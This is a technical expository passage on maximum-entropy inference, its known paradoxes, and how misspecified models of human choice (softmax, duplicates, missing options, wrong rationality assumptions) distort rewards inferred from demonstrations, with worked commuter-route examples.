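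Caticha defends ordinary entropy on other grounds and calls the criteria for choosing it purely pragmatic. Scientists must be able to study one part of the world without understanding all of it, so a useful method should treat systems as independent until there is evidence of a connection. This is a good reason to prefer ordinary entropy, but it is a weaker claim than that of Shore and Johnson, who set out to show that any other rule would give conflicting answers to the same problem.

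### A change of mind the observer can foresee

Under Bayes's rule, a reasoner who learns that an event has occurred adopts the probabilities he already held conditional on that event. His present probability for anything must therefore equal the average of the probabilities he expects to hold later. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in 1971 that maximum entropy violates this condition. Caticha uses a three-sided die to explain the problem, and the commuter's three routes have the same structure.

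Suppose an observer knows nothing about her habits and gives each route a probability of one third. He will soon learn her average motorway mileage and choose the maximum-entropy probabilities that match it. If the average is 5 miles, he will keep the mixed route at 33%. If it is 2 or 8, he will lower the mixed route to 24%, and if it is 0 or 10, he will lower it to zero. No possible average would make him raise it. If he thinks every average from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the expected value of his later probability for the mixed route is 23.6%. It can equal his current 33.3% only if he is already certain that she averages exactly 5 miles.

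He can also lose money this way. At his present probability, he would pay 0.33 for a ticket that pays 1 if she takes the mixed route on her next trip. After learning the average, he would sell the ticket at his new price, which can never be higher than what he paid. In the thermodynamic version, someone who knows nothing about a physical system has to be certain that it is infinitely hot.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld discussed the die version in *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986). He thought his objections applied generally, but he did not dismiss the method's practical successes. He suggested that researchers might avoid the conflict by using extra assumptions from their own fields, and he called for examining each case separately.

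Caticha replies that the argument confuses two states of knowledge. An observer who has no reason to single out motorway miles could equally consider a feature that scores the town road 5, the mixed route 10 and the motorway 0. The same reasoning would then lower his probability for the town road. So he should ignore all such unknown averages and keep a probability of one third for each route. An observer who knows that motorway miles are the relevant quantity isn't completely ignorant and should start with 23.6% for the mixed route.

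This removes the contradiction but limits what maximum entropy can do. Researchers who infer rewards choose their features in advance because they believe those features matter, so they resemble the better-informed observer. Before they see any trips, their predictions depend on a prior over the averages or the reward weights. Maximum entropy supplies the exponential formula but not this prior.

### Judy Benjamin

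*A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) presents a problem in which the reasoner starts with definite probabilities. Judy Benjamin, a soldier from a film comedy, is lost during war games. Her Blue Army holds half the area and the Red Army the other half. Each half has a headquarters area and a second company area, and she gives each of the four a probability of 25%. An officer then tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she is in red territory, but that if she is, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the red headquarters area.

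The message seems to have no bearing on whether she is in red or blue territory. But if she minimises relative entropy, her probability of being in blue territory rises from 50% to about 53%. Let r be her new probability for red. The relative entropy from her old distribution, in nats, is

r log(r/0.5) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/0.5) + 0.131 r

The sum of the first two terms is smallest when r stays at 0.5. The last term measures how far the 3 to 1 split within red territory is from an even split, weighted by r, so Judy can reduce it by moving some probability to blue. The total is smallest at r/(1 − r) = exp(−0.131) = 0.877, which makes r about 47%. More extreme odds would lower r further.

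| Odds within red territory | Red headquarters | Red second company | Blue territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| 7 to 1 | 37% | 5% | 58% |
| Certainly headquarters | 33% | 0% | 67% |

Odds of 3 to 1 for the second company area would also raise the probability of blue territory to 53%. Before the radio message arrives, Judy can therefore predict that any odds except even ones will make her more confident that she is on friendly ground. Van Fraassen compares this to wishful thinking.

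The philosopher P. M. Williams replied with an argument about the bottom row of the table, where Judy has become certain that she is not in the red second company area. If she applies Bayes's rule to that fact, the remaining three areas get a probability of one third each, so blue gets 67%, as in the table. If less extreme odds had no effect on blue, its probability would jump from 50% to 67% when she became certain. Van Fraassen accepted that this might be the beginning of the justification he was looking for.

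Grove and Halpern (1997) argue in *Probability Update* that ordinary conditioning can handle the message and agrees with intuition. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) explains that they use a larger set of possibilities, which includes what headquarters might say, and that each blue quadrant stays at 25%.

For example, suppose the officer has a clue about which red area she would be in. If she is in red territory, the clue points to the correct area 75% of the time. If she is in blue territory, it is equally likely to point to either. The probability of a clue pointing to headquarters is then 75% in the red headquarters area, 25% in the red second company area and 50% in blue territory. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.1875, 0.0625 and 0.25. The last is half of the total, so the probability of blue territory stays at one half.

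If the clue were always correct in red territory, the probability of blue would stay at 50%. Williams's 67% is correct if the officer reports only that she isn't in the red second company area, and would have reported the same if she were in any of the other three areas. A Bayesian therefore needs to know how the message came about, even when its content is certain.

*Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (McCutcheon, 2019) discusses Anubav Vasudevan's interpretation, in which someone who minimises relative entropy assumes that the informant has left out nothing relevant. Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn instead favour minimising relative entropy in the opposite direction, D(q‖p), where q is the old distribution. This keeps the probability of blue at 50%.

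Their alternative also has odd results. In the earlier example, two commuters in different cities each use the motorway on 70% of days. Minimising D(q‖p) gives a 51% probability that both are on the motorway, 19% that only the first is, 19% that only the second is, and 11% that neither is. The first driver's choice would then be evidence about the second driver's, although nothing connects them. Minimising relative entropy in the usual direction keeps the two choices independent, but it raises Judy's probability for blue.

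Under the worst-case argument, the 53% is a hedge. Suppose Judy's score is the reduction in log loss compared with her old forecast. If she leaves blue at 50% and adopts the 3 to 1 odds within red, her expected gain is 0.131 nats in red territory and zero in blue. If she raises blue to 53%, her expected gain is 0.063 nats in either. The increase is not evidence that she is safer, so the officer's message gives her no reason to hide less from red patrols.

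### An average as an observed event

A defender of maximum entropy can deny that it conflicts with Bayes by distinguishing constraints from events. Bayes's rule applies to an event, such as ten trips totalling 80 motorway miles, whereas a constraint, such as the commuter's expected mileage being 8, is a statement about a probability distribution. Uffink argues that whether the two methods conflict depends crucially on the rule for turning data into constraints.

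The conditional limit theorem, which Jan van Campenhout and Thomas Cover proved in one form in 1981, connects the maximum-entropy rule to Bayesian conditioning when the average is an observed event. Suppose N trials are independent, each with distribution q, and an observer learns only that their average was F. As N grows, the observer's probabilities for any one trial approach the distribution with the smallest relative entropy from q among those with average F. If q is uniform, this is the maximum-entropy distribution.

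For example, three mixtures of ten trips total 80 miles:

- four mixed and six motorway trips, in 210 possible orders
- one town, two mixed and seven motorway trips, in 360 orders
- two town and eight motorway trips, in 45 orders

If all 615 sequences are equally likely, a trip picked at random from the ten has a 7.3% chance of using the town road, 25.4% the mixed route and 67.3% the motorway. The maximum-entropy figures are 8.2%, 23.6% and 68.2%. Doubling the number of trips roughly halves the differences. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, a set of online notes, describes the counterpart in physics, where the probabilities of the states of a small part of a large system in equilibrium follow the same exponential form.

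The theorem justifies the maximum-entropy probabilities only for trips that contributed to the average. It assumes that trips are independent and that each route has a known probability of one third, so the average of the first ten trips doesn't change the probabilities for tomorrow's trip. To learn about tomorrow from past trips, the observer needs a prior over the commuter's unknown route probabilities.

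### The three-sided die

Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, used such a prior. They imagine a three-sided die from a novelty shop. A friend has thrown it many times and reports only that the average was 2. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of one third. Neapolitan and Jiang instead treat every set of probabilities with that average as equally likely. Faces 1 and 3 must then have the same probability, between zero and one half, and face 2 has the rest. Averaging over these possibilities gives faces 1 and 3 a probability of one quarter each and face 2 a probability of one half.

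Bayes's rule gives the same result if we assume that every set of counts with an average of 2 is equally probable. The probability of a 2 on the next throw then approaches one half as the number of past throws grows.

Miller and Soleimani (2015), in *On an Objective Basis for the Maximum Entropy Principle*, replied with Jaynes's counting argument. A thousand throws can produce equal frequencies in more than 10²⁴ times as many orders as frequencies of 25%, 50% and 25%. Miller and Soleimani see no evidence for treating all sets of probabilities as equally likely. They also object that frequencies approach the die's true probabilities over many throws, which they consider incompatible with treating all sets of counts as equally probable.

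The second objection is unconvincing. If all sets of probabilities are equally likely at the start, then all sets of counts are equally likely too, for any number of throws. The frequencies still approach the true probabilities, but nobody knows those in advance. The counting argument is correct, but it assumes independent throws of a fair die, which the buyer of a novelty die has little reason to expect.

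Neapolitan and Jiang accept the maximum-entropy answer for a die from a shop known to sell fair equipment. For the commuter's average of 8 miles, their approach gives 10%, 20% and 70%, which is close to the maximum-entropy figures, so the dispute would matter little in that case. Further data could also settle the dispute. Miller and Soleimani point out that if the friend also reported an average square of 4.5, maximum entropy would itself give 25%, 50% and 25%.

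### Margins of error and the number of demonstrations

Miller and Soleimani consider inaccurate constraints an open problem. They credit a 2004 paper by Miroslav Dudík, Steven Phillips and Robert Schapire with a framework that relaxes the constraints, so that each expected value only has to be close to its sample average. Let εⱼ be the margin allowed for feature j. Maximising entropy within these margins is equivalent to choosing the weights θ that maximise

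θ · f̃ − log Z(θ) − Σ εⱼ |θⱼ|

The first two terms are the average log-probability of the demonstrations, and the last is a penalty on large reward weights. With a single feature and a positive weight, setting the derivative to zero gives

expected average = f̃ − ε

With a margin of 1 mile, the fitted average for the commuter's ten trips is 7 miles, and the weight on motorway miles falls from 0.212 to 0.128. With a margin of 3 miles or more, the weight is zero because equal use of the three routes already fits. If she had taken the motorway on every trip, a margin of 1 mile would give a weight of 0.345 instead of an infinite one.

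The relaxed version also restores the worst-case guarantee when the true average lies within the margin. If the true average is 7 miles, the relaxed forecast has an expected log loss of 0.975 nats, compared with 1.019 for the forecast that assumes exactly 8. If the true average is 8, the relaxed forecast does slightly worse, with a loss of 0.847 compared with 0.807.

Peter Cheeseman and John Stutz propose a different solution in *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005), an earlier paper than the one of the same title cited above. They put a probability distribution over the uncertain average and calculate the maximum-entropy answer for each possible value, which gives a probability distribution over answers. Jaynes had mentioned a similar approach but called it ad hoc. Cheeseman and Stutz warn that the predictions still assume that no significant constraint is missing.

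Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient for a chosen margin. If each of k features has a range of R, all the sample averages lie within ε of the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ when

n ≥ (R² / 2ε²) log(2k/δ)

The commuter's motorway mileage ranges from 0 to 10, and 185 independent trips are enough to estimate its average to within 1 mile with 95% confidence. For 22 features with the same range, 339 trips are enough, so extra features add relatively few trips. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many trips. These figures are cautious because they allow for the most variable behaviour possible. If her mileage varies as much as it did in the ten recorded trips, about 42 trips would be enough for the single feature.

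If the learner then matches the sample averages exactly, its averages are also within ε of her true averages. Under the conditions of Abbeel and Ng's bound, its expected reward is within ε of hers.

Some features have far less data than others. An observer may have 185 trips but only six on icy mornings, so he needs a wider margin for what she does on ice. Giving each feature its own margin allows for this, but Miller and Soleimani think that researchers still lack a principled way to handle constraints based on samples of different sizes. A large sample also can't make up for a feature that the observer didn't record, such as how often she crosses the railway.

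## Does the answer depend on how the options are listed?

A maximum-entropy reasoner also has to decide what counts as a separate outcome. The commuter's records don't determine that there are three routes. Suppose the town road splits to go around a church, and an observer lists the two ways around as separate routes. Before he knows her habits, maximum entropy gives each of the four routes a probability of one quarter, so the motorway's probability falls from 33% to 25%. When he learns that she averages 8 motorway miles, he gets about 10% for the two town routes combined, 19% for the mixed route and 70% for the motorway, compared with 8%, 24% and 68% on the original list. Splitting the town road raises the inferred reward for a motorway mile from 0.212 to 0.260, even though he has learned nothing more about her driving.

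The softmax rule has the same weakness as a model of choice, because it gives every listed option its own share of the probability.

### One outcome or several

Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, consider someone who knows nothing about an object and wants the probability that it is colourful. If her vocabulary has only the word "colourful", maximum entropy gives 1/2. If it has "red", "blue" and "green" instead, and "colourful" means at least one of them, there are eight combinations and only one is colourless, so maximum entropy gives 7/8.

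In another of their examples, the reasoner knows that half of all birds fly. With the terms "bird" and "flies", maximum entropy gives a probability of one half that something is a bird. The terms "bird" and "flying bird" express the same information about birds but allow only three possibilities (a flying bird, a bird that doesn't fly and something else), so the probability rises to two thirds.

### Units and coordinates

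For a continuous quantity, the sum in the entropy formula becomes an integral, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, and the result depends on the units of x. If a journey takes between 20 and 40 minutes and every duration is equally likely, the entropy is log 20, or 3.00 nats. In hours, the same distribution has an entropy of log(1/3), or −1.10 nats. Changing from minutes to hours lowers the entropy of every distribution by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

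The ranking does change when the observer switches from duration to speed, which is the kind of change Shore and Johnson's coordinate requirement was meant to deal with. For a 20-mile journey, an observer who maximises entropy over durations gives a 50% chance that it takes less than half an hour, while one who maximises entropy over speeds gives 67%.

Jaynes acknowledged this ambiguity in 1968 and concluded that continuous problems need a further principle. The standard repair is to maximise

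−∫ p(x) log [p(x) / m(x)] dx

where m is a reference measure, which gives each part of the range a starting weight. This is relative entropy with its sign reversed, so the answer no longer depends on the coordinates. But with no constraints beyond the range, the answer is simply proportional to m. The reference measure therefore has to represent complete ignorance, and someone has to choose it.

Jaynes proposed choosing it by symmetry. The reasoner looks for changes that turn the problem into an equivalent one, and requires the same probabilities in both. Suppose the observer knows so little about the journey's duration that stretching the time scale by any factor a would leave him with the same problem. Then m must satisfy

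m(t) = a m(at)

Setting t = 1 gives m(a) = m(1)/a, so m is proportional to 1/t. This measure gives the same weight to the range from 10 to 20 minutes as to the range from 20 to 40. The same argument applied to speed gives 1/v, the same measure in different coordinates. Within the known limits, both observers now give a 58% chance that the journey takes less than half an hour.

Jaynes claimed that this method removes the ambiguity in many problems, including some of the most important in practice. The observer must still judge which problems are equivalent. If he thinks that adding a few minutes to every duration would leave his problem unchanged, the method makes m constant and the chance returns to 50%. Someone who knows that the journey is a commute may accept neither symmetry, because he already knows that a commute doesn't take five seconds or five days.

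Jaynes was more confident about discrete problems. He reported that in several years of use in physics and engineering, he had not found one where maximum entropy failed to give a useful and reasonable result. Physics often supplies a list of states, such as the energy levels of an atom, but nothing comparable fixes the number of routes through a city. The examples of the colourful object and the birds are also both discrete.

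### What a rule must give up

Halpern and Koller asked whether some other rule could avoid the problem. They call a rule representation independent if it gives the same conclusions after any redescription that adds no logical information. They proved that when such a rule starts only from certainties, it can conclude essentially nothing beyond what follows logically.

To see why, suppose a rule gives the motorway a probability of α, strictly between 0 and 1, when the observer knows only that the commuter either takes it or doesn't. Now divide the motorway trips into three kinds according to the slip road she uses. She either uses the first slip road or doesn't, so the same rule must give that kind of trip a probability of α, and likewise the other two. The three kinds together make up all the motorway trips, whose probability must still be α, so 3α would have to equal α, which is impossible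 when α is positive.

They also proved that no representation-independent rule can treat unrelated matters as independent by default. The strong reading of system independence, one of Shore and Johnson's axioms, requires this default. The assumption that leads to the logarithm therefore also makes the answer depend on how the options are described.

One response is that the choice of vocabulary carries information. Someone who lists three colours and a single "colourless" category may have reasons to do so. Halpern and Koller find this partly convincing, but they describe two agents whose sensors give them different vocabularies and who have not yet observed anything. It seems unreasonable for these agents to disagree about the distance to a tree merely because their vocabularies differ.

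They compromise by starting from a prior distribution, or a set of them, and minimising relative entropy. The conclusions then stay the same under a redescription exactly when the priors for the two descriptions match. For example, an observer who starts with one third for each route can divide the town road's third equally between the two ways round the church. After learning the average of 8 miles, he still gets the original 8%, 24% and 68%. Ordinary maximum entropy gives the same answer only under redescriptions that preserve the uniform prior, such as splitting every outcome into the same number of parts. The observer can therefore choose priors that keep his answer the same under the redescriptions he considers reasonable, but he has to decide which ones those are.

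### Red bus and blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the corresponding objection to Luce's choice rule in 1960. In the version that became popular, a traveller goes to work by car half the time and by red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The softmax rule keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, so it predicts one third for each option. But a traveller who doesn't care about colour would presumably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

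The economists' derivation of the softmax rule assumes that each option's hidden reward is independent of the others, and that assumption fails here. A traveller who takes the bus because she wants to read has the same reason to take either bus, so the hidden rewards of the two buses are correlated.

In a modern example from Pitis, a language model chooses among 11 equally valuable responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax rule gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 10/11, or 91%, and the one distinct response 9%.

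The same assumption misleads a learner that infers rewards from choices. Suppose a person regards the ten paraphrases as one answer and picks the distinct response half the time. Each paraphrase then gets 5% of her choices, a tenth of the distinct response's share. With β = 1, the learner explains the 10 to 1 odds by an extra reward of

log(0.50 / 0.05) = log 10 ≈ 2.3

for the distinct response. This extra reward does not exist, since she values both answers equally. With a hundred paraphrases, the error would be log 100, or 4.6. More observations would only make the learner more certain of it.

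Duplicates can even reverse the sign of an inferred preference. Suppose the learner's map lists several versions of the commuter's motorway trip, each with 10 motorway miles but a different combination of slip roads. She still averages 8 motorway miles, and the learner fits the path model as before.

| Motorway versions on the list | Inferred reward per motorway mile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.212 |
| 3 | 0.072 |
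| 6 | −0.010 |
| 10 | −0.068 |

With ten versions, a driver who chose at random from the 12 listed trips would average 8.75 motorway miles. An average of 8 is below that, so the learner treats it as evidence that the commuter avoids motorways. The path model removed label bias, which makes predictions depend on where the roads divide, but its predictions still depend on how many paths the map contains.

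Pitis defends the softmax rule for agents whose actions are genuinely distinct, because an engineer can add or remove actions without adjusting the odds among the rest. He also suggests testing whether the odds between two actions change when other actions are added or removed.

### Grouping similar options

Nested logit, which Daniel McFadden published in 1978, deals with duplicates by sorting the options into groups, called nests. Within nest k, the softmax rule applies with its own inverse temperature βₖ. The nest as a whole has the value

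Vₖ = (1/βₖ) log Σ exp(βₖ Q(a))

where the sum runs over the options in the nest. The probability of choosing nest k is proportional to exp(μVₖ), where μ sets how strongly people favour better nests.

In Pitis's example, the ten paraphrases can go in one nest and the distinct response in another, with every response given a value of zero. The first nest then has a value of (log 10)/βₖ and the second has a value of zero, so the odds in favour of the paraphrases are 10 to the power μ/βₖ. If μ = βₖ, the odds are 10 to 1, as under the ordinary softmax rule. If μ = 1 and βₖ = 10, they are about 1.26 to 1, which gives the paraphrases 56%. If the distinct response were chosen half the time, a learner with these settings would infer that its reward is only 0.23 higher than that of each paraphrase.

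The researcher has to choose the nests, and some options could go in more than one. The commuter's mixed route shares a stretch of motorway with the motorway route and some streets with the town road. If the researcher puts it in a nest with one of them, the model doesn't account for its similarity to the other.

### Weighting by similarity

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, replaced nests with a continuous measure of similarity. They were interested in robots, whose possible movements form a continuum and don't divide naturally into groups. Their model, called LESS, gives a path ξ a probability proportional to

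exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

where R is the reward and the sum adds up the path's similarity s to every path on the list, including itself. The similarity of two paths depends on the distance d between their features and falls in proportion to exp(−d²/2σ²). With ten identical paraphrases and one completely different response, each paraphrase has a total similarity ten times that of the distinct response. The paraphrases therefore share half the probability, and the learner infers no extra reward.

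The width σ determines which options count as similar. If σ is very small, nearly identical paths count as unrelated, and the model becomes the softmax rule. The same happens if σ is very large, because every path is then equally similar to every other and the denominators are all the same. Bobu and colleagues automatically choose the σ that best describes how a sample of paths is spread over the features.

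The first test of LESS on people's choices was an online study in which participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group could choose between two equally long paths, one on each side of the obstacle, and 47.5% went left. A second group had two more paths on the right, similar to the original right-hand path and just as long. The softmax rule predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%.

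Bobu and colleagues report that the result differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from their own. However, the second group had only 37 people, and the test treats the first group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from 40 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.08 against the softmax rule, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicted.

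Bobu and colleagues then used simulated demonstrators to test whether a better model of choice leads to better inference. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from LESS and 1,200 from the softmax rule. Each learner gave the true reward a higher probability when its own model had generated the demonstrations. The advantage of LESS therefore depends on whether people choose the way it assumes.

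The simulations also showed that the softmax learner infers too little from a demonstrated path with many close neighbours, because they take up much of the probability, and too much from a path with few. LESS reduces both errors, but it must be given the features that make paths seem similar. In one simulation, the demonstrators' sense of similarity depended on two features that the learner had not been given, and LESS still did better than the softmax rule. Bobu and colleagues caution that if such a feature makes every option look different to the demonstrator, she will behave much as the softmax rule predicts.

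### A robot arm and a coffee mug

In the last experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug. They had to keep it close to the table in one task, away from a laptop in another and away from their own body in a third. A robot can't list every path its arm could take, so it has to compare a demonstration with a sample of them. Bobu and colleagues drew ten samples at each of five sizes, from 10 to 1,000 paths. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the researchers measured consistency instead of accuracy, by checking how much the inferred reward varied between samples of the same size.

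For single demonstrations of the laptop task, LESS was more consistent when the sample had up to 100 paths, but the two methods did not differ significantly with 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar trend. In the task of keeping the mug away from the body, the methods differed significantly only with 1,000 paths.

When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, softmax inference became more consistent than LESS. They suggest that the demonstrations with few neighbours dominate softmax inference, so that it reaches much the same conclusion with every sample. That conclusion could be consistently wrong, and they say it is unclear which method is more accurate here. The robot experiment therefore supports LESS mainly for learning from one demonstration with a small sample of alternatives.

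### Duplicates in preference training

Near-duplicates also matter when developers train language models on human preferences. According to Pitis, Xu and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models that assume independence of irrelevant alternatives systematically misrank responses when one kind of response has many near-duplicates among the candidates.

Suppose 60% of readers prefer a cautious answer and 40% prefer a bold one. Each reader picks a favourite from three paraphrases of the cautious answer and one bold answer. If the cautious readers split evenly, each paraphrase gets 20% of the choices and the bold answer gets 40%. A softmax reward model fitted to these choices scores the bold answer log 2, or about 0.69, higher than each paraphrase, because readers chose it twice as often. Training towards high scores would then favour the answer that most readers like less.

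Comparing two responses at a time would avoid the misranking in this example, because each cautious paraphrase would beat the bold answer 60 to 40. But duplicates would still affect what the language model produces. Suppose the original model gives the four responses equal probability, and developers train it on the correct scores with a relative-entropy penalty of weight 1. Each cautious paraphrase ends up 1.5 times as probable as the bold answer, so the three together get 82% of the probability, well above the 60% of readers who prefer them.

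Pitis recommends grouping similar responses into nests, no matter how developers collect the preferences. As far as he knows, nobody has developed preference training based on nested logit.

### Options the person did not have

Even a learner that handles duplicates correctly can be wrong about which options were available. Suppose roadworks close the motorway and the commuter takes the mixed route, but the learner thinks the motorway is open. It initially considers the motorway equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less to her than each of the other routes. With β = 1, her choice is twice as probable if she dislikes the motorway, so the learner raises the probability that she dislikes it to 67%. After five such mornings the probability is 97%, although choices made while the motorway is closed are no evidence of whether she likes it.

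Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan call this choice-set misspecification. They studied it with simulated people and robots on grids containing patches of lava. The person picked the best path from one set, and the robot interpreted it as the best path from a different set. The robot tried to infer how the person valued each step of the journey and avoiding lava.

When both sets contained the best possible path, the errors were fairly mild. A robot that assumed too few options tended to be overconfident, because it had fewer alternatives to explain, while one that assumed too many tended to be underconfident. The effects on performance roughly cancelled out, because if a mistake hurts the robot in one case, the reverse mistake helps it in another.

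The worst results came when the person's set of paths lacked the best one and only partly overlapped with the robot's. Suppose the commuter knows two roads, one that takes 30 minutes with a toll of 2 and another that takes 28 minutes with a toll of 5. She picks the first to save money. The learner's map lacks the second road but includes two new bypasses she has never heard of, one that takes 25 minutes and is free and another that takes 20 minutes with a toll of 1. Her choice is the slowest and most expensive road on the learner's list, so the learner infers that she likes long journeys and paying tolls.

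If the second road had also been on the learner's list, the learner would have had some evidence that she avoids tolls. Adding every road on the map would not be enough, because the list would still include the bypasses. The learner needs information about which roads she was aware of that morning, and a record of her trips does not contain it.

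## What a wrong model of the demonstrator costs

A learner can be wrong about the roads a driver knew, the traffic she expected, how far ahead she planned or how carefully she chose. Skalse and Abate's theorems show that several of these mistakes can make the inferred reward badly wrong in the worst case, but the worst case may be rare. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the model of the demonstrator.

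The learner assumes a policy for each possible reward and picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most probable. The error in the model of the person is the relative entropy of the person's real behaviour from the assumed behaviour. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones.

### A hostile demonstrator and a bound

Their pessimistic theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, such as steering. For any model the learner assumes, any demonstrations it sees and any difference, however small, there is a possible demonstrator who stays within that difference of the model in every state and for every reward. The observed actions are the ones this demonstrator is most likely to take, yet the squared error in the reward the learner infers is more than half the largest possible value.

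The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the observed actions. Suppose a driver turned the wheel by 12.41 degrees, and a second driver with quite different preferences has a sharp peak in probability at exactly that angle. If the peak is narrow enough, it adds almost nothing to the relative entropy, but it makes the observed turn more likely than any other. Real drivers don't have such peaks, because someone who often turns the wheel by 12.41 degrees also often turns it by 12.42.

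The optimistic theorem rules these peaks out. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, at a rate of at least c. Then

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average relative entropy

where the average covers the states the person visits under her true reward.

With unlimited data, the learner infers the parameters that minimize its average log loss. At the true parameters, this loss exceeds the lowest that any model could achieve by the relative entropy, so changing the parameters can lower it by at most that amount. The curvature condition means that parameters at a distance d from the inferred ones have a loss at least cd²/2 higher. For the true parameters, cd²/2 therefore can't exceed the relative entropy, which limits their distance from the inferred ones.

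Suppose the motorway is worth 1 more to the commuter than the town road. A softmax model with β = 1 predicts that she takes it on 73% of trips, but she takes it on 65%. The relative entropy is 0.016 nats. The learner infers a reward difference of log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, so its error is 0.38. If it considers only differences between 0 and 2, c is 0.105 and the theorem limits the error to 0.55. If it considers differences up to 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the limit rises to 2.2. The guarantee is weak when the learner must allow for very strong preferences, because such preferences make choices nearly certain, so the choices hardly change with the reward.

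Hong and colleagues describe the condition informally as requiring that, as the reward for something rises, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. They give a simple navigation problem in which this fails. Their theorem also assumes that only one reward fits the behaviour, which excludes the ambiguity behind some of Skalse and Abate's worst cases, such as the rewards of −94 and 100 for a trip to the shop. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

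Hong and colleagues also derive limits for particular biases. If the person discounts by γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, the average relative entropy is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

With five actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, the formula gives 100 nats, which is too large to be useful. It guarantees that the error disappears as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, but it doesn't guarantee a small error when the discount factor is wrong by an ordinary amount.

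### Simulated travellers and ten human pilots

Experiments give a better idea of the size of the error. Hong and colleagues simulated a traveller on a grid who avoids lava while heading for a goal worth an unknown amount, always more than 1. She can also settle for a waypoint worth 1. Three in ten of her moves go astray. Some simulated travellers underestimated this risk, and others gave later rewards too little weight. The learner inferred the value of the goal by assuming a softmax traveller with neither bias.

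On all three maps, the error in the reward grew less than proportionally with the relative entropy. A false belief of a given size caused more error on one map than on the others, but it also changed the traveller's behaviour more there. Relative entropy was therefore a better guide to the error than the size of the false belief was.

The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from the flights of simulated pilots, who either misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished their training.

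For the human test, ten people played a version of the game with simplified controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues pooled the flights and trained a policy to copy them, a method called behaviour cloning. They treated this policy as the true human and varied the learner's model in steps from a near-optimal pilot to the human policy. The inferred position became more accurate as the model did, and no small error in the model led to a very large error in the inferred reward.

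This supports the milder reading for a mistake that people really make. But the learner had to infer only one number, and the human policy was an average of ten people, which may hide individual habits. The researchers also set the players' goal, which allowed them to measure the error.

### Mistakes as evidence

According to Hong and colleagues, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in 2021 that a learner can infer a reward more accurately from an irrational demonstrator than from an optimal one if it knows the demonstrator's type of irrationality.

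Alice's walk past the doughnut shop shows how this is possible. A learner that knows how she discounts can use her lapse to infer both a lower and an upper limit on the value of the café meal. If she had discounted consistently and walked straight to the café, the learner would have found only a lower limit.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found a similar benefit with simulated demonstrators who are still learning. In one of its examples, a person chooses between two actions that lead to an apple or a banana. Suppose each action gives an apple half the time and a banana half the time. A softmax chooser who knows this picks each action equally often, so her choices don't show which fruit she prefers.

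Now suppose that she doesn't know the odds and judges each action by what it last gave her. Her favourite fruit is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and an untried action is worth 0. If her first choice brings an apple, she repeats it with probability 73% if she prefers apples and 27% if she prefers bananas (with β = 1). Her reaction to the apple is therefore evidence of her taste, and an observer who initially thought both preferences equally likely and sees her repeat the choice now gives a 73% probability to her preferring apples.

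Giles and Chan also ran 150 simulations on a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions. With β = 2, the learning demonstrators revealed more about the reward than those who already knew the grid. With β = 10, they revealed less, because demonstrators who know the grid and choose carefully make the reward clear from the start.

The benefit disappeared when the observer used the wrong model. If the observer assumed that a learning demonstrator already knew the grid, then after 181 trajectories it gave the true reward a probability barely above the 4% expected from guessing among 25 rewards. The opposite mistake was about as bad. The early trajectories did the most harm, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. Observers that knew the demonstrator was learning, but had the details of the learning rule wrong, still did well in most cases.

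This is a much greater loss than Hong and colleagues found with their half-trained pilots. However, those pilots did not change while the learner watched, whereas Giles and Chan's demonstrators began by choosing at random and changed after every attempt. These demonstrators also followed textbook rules, so the results don't show how much real novices would reveal.

### Assuming the wrong β

A constant error in β only rescales the inferred reward, unless something else fixes the reward's size, as the prior does in Bayesian methods. Suppose a learner's prior for the difference in value between two routes is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learner sees the commuter take the motorway once. If it assumes β = 1, the most probable difference is 0.40, which implies she would take the motorway 60% of the time. If it assumes β = 5, the most probable difference is only slightly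 larger, at 0.46, but the predicted probability is 91%. The learner that assumes careful choices predicts her choices much more confidently from one trip, which may have been a fluke.

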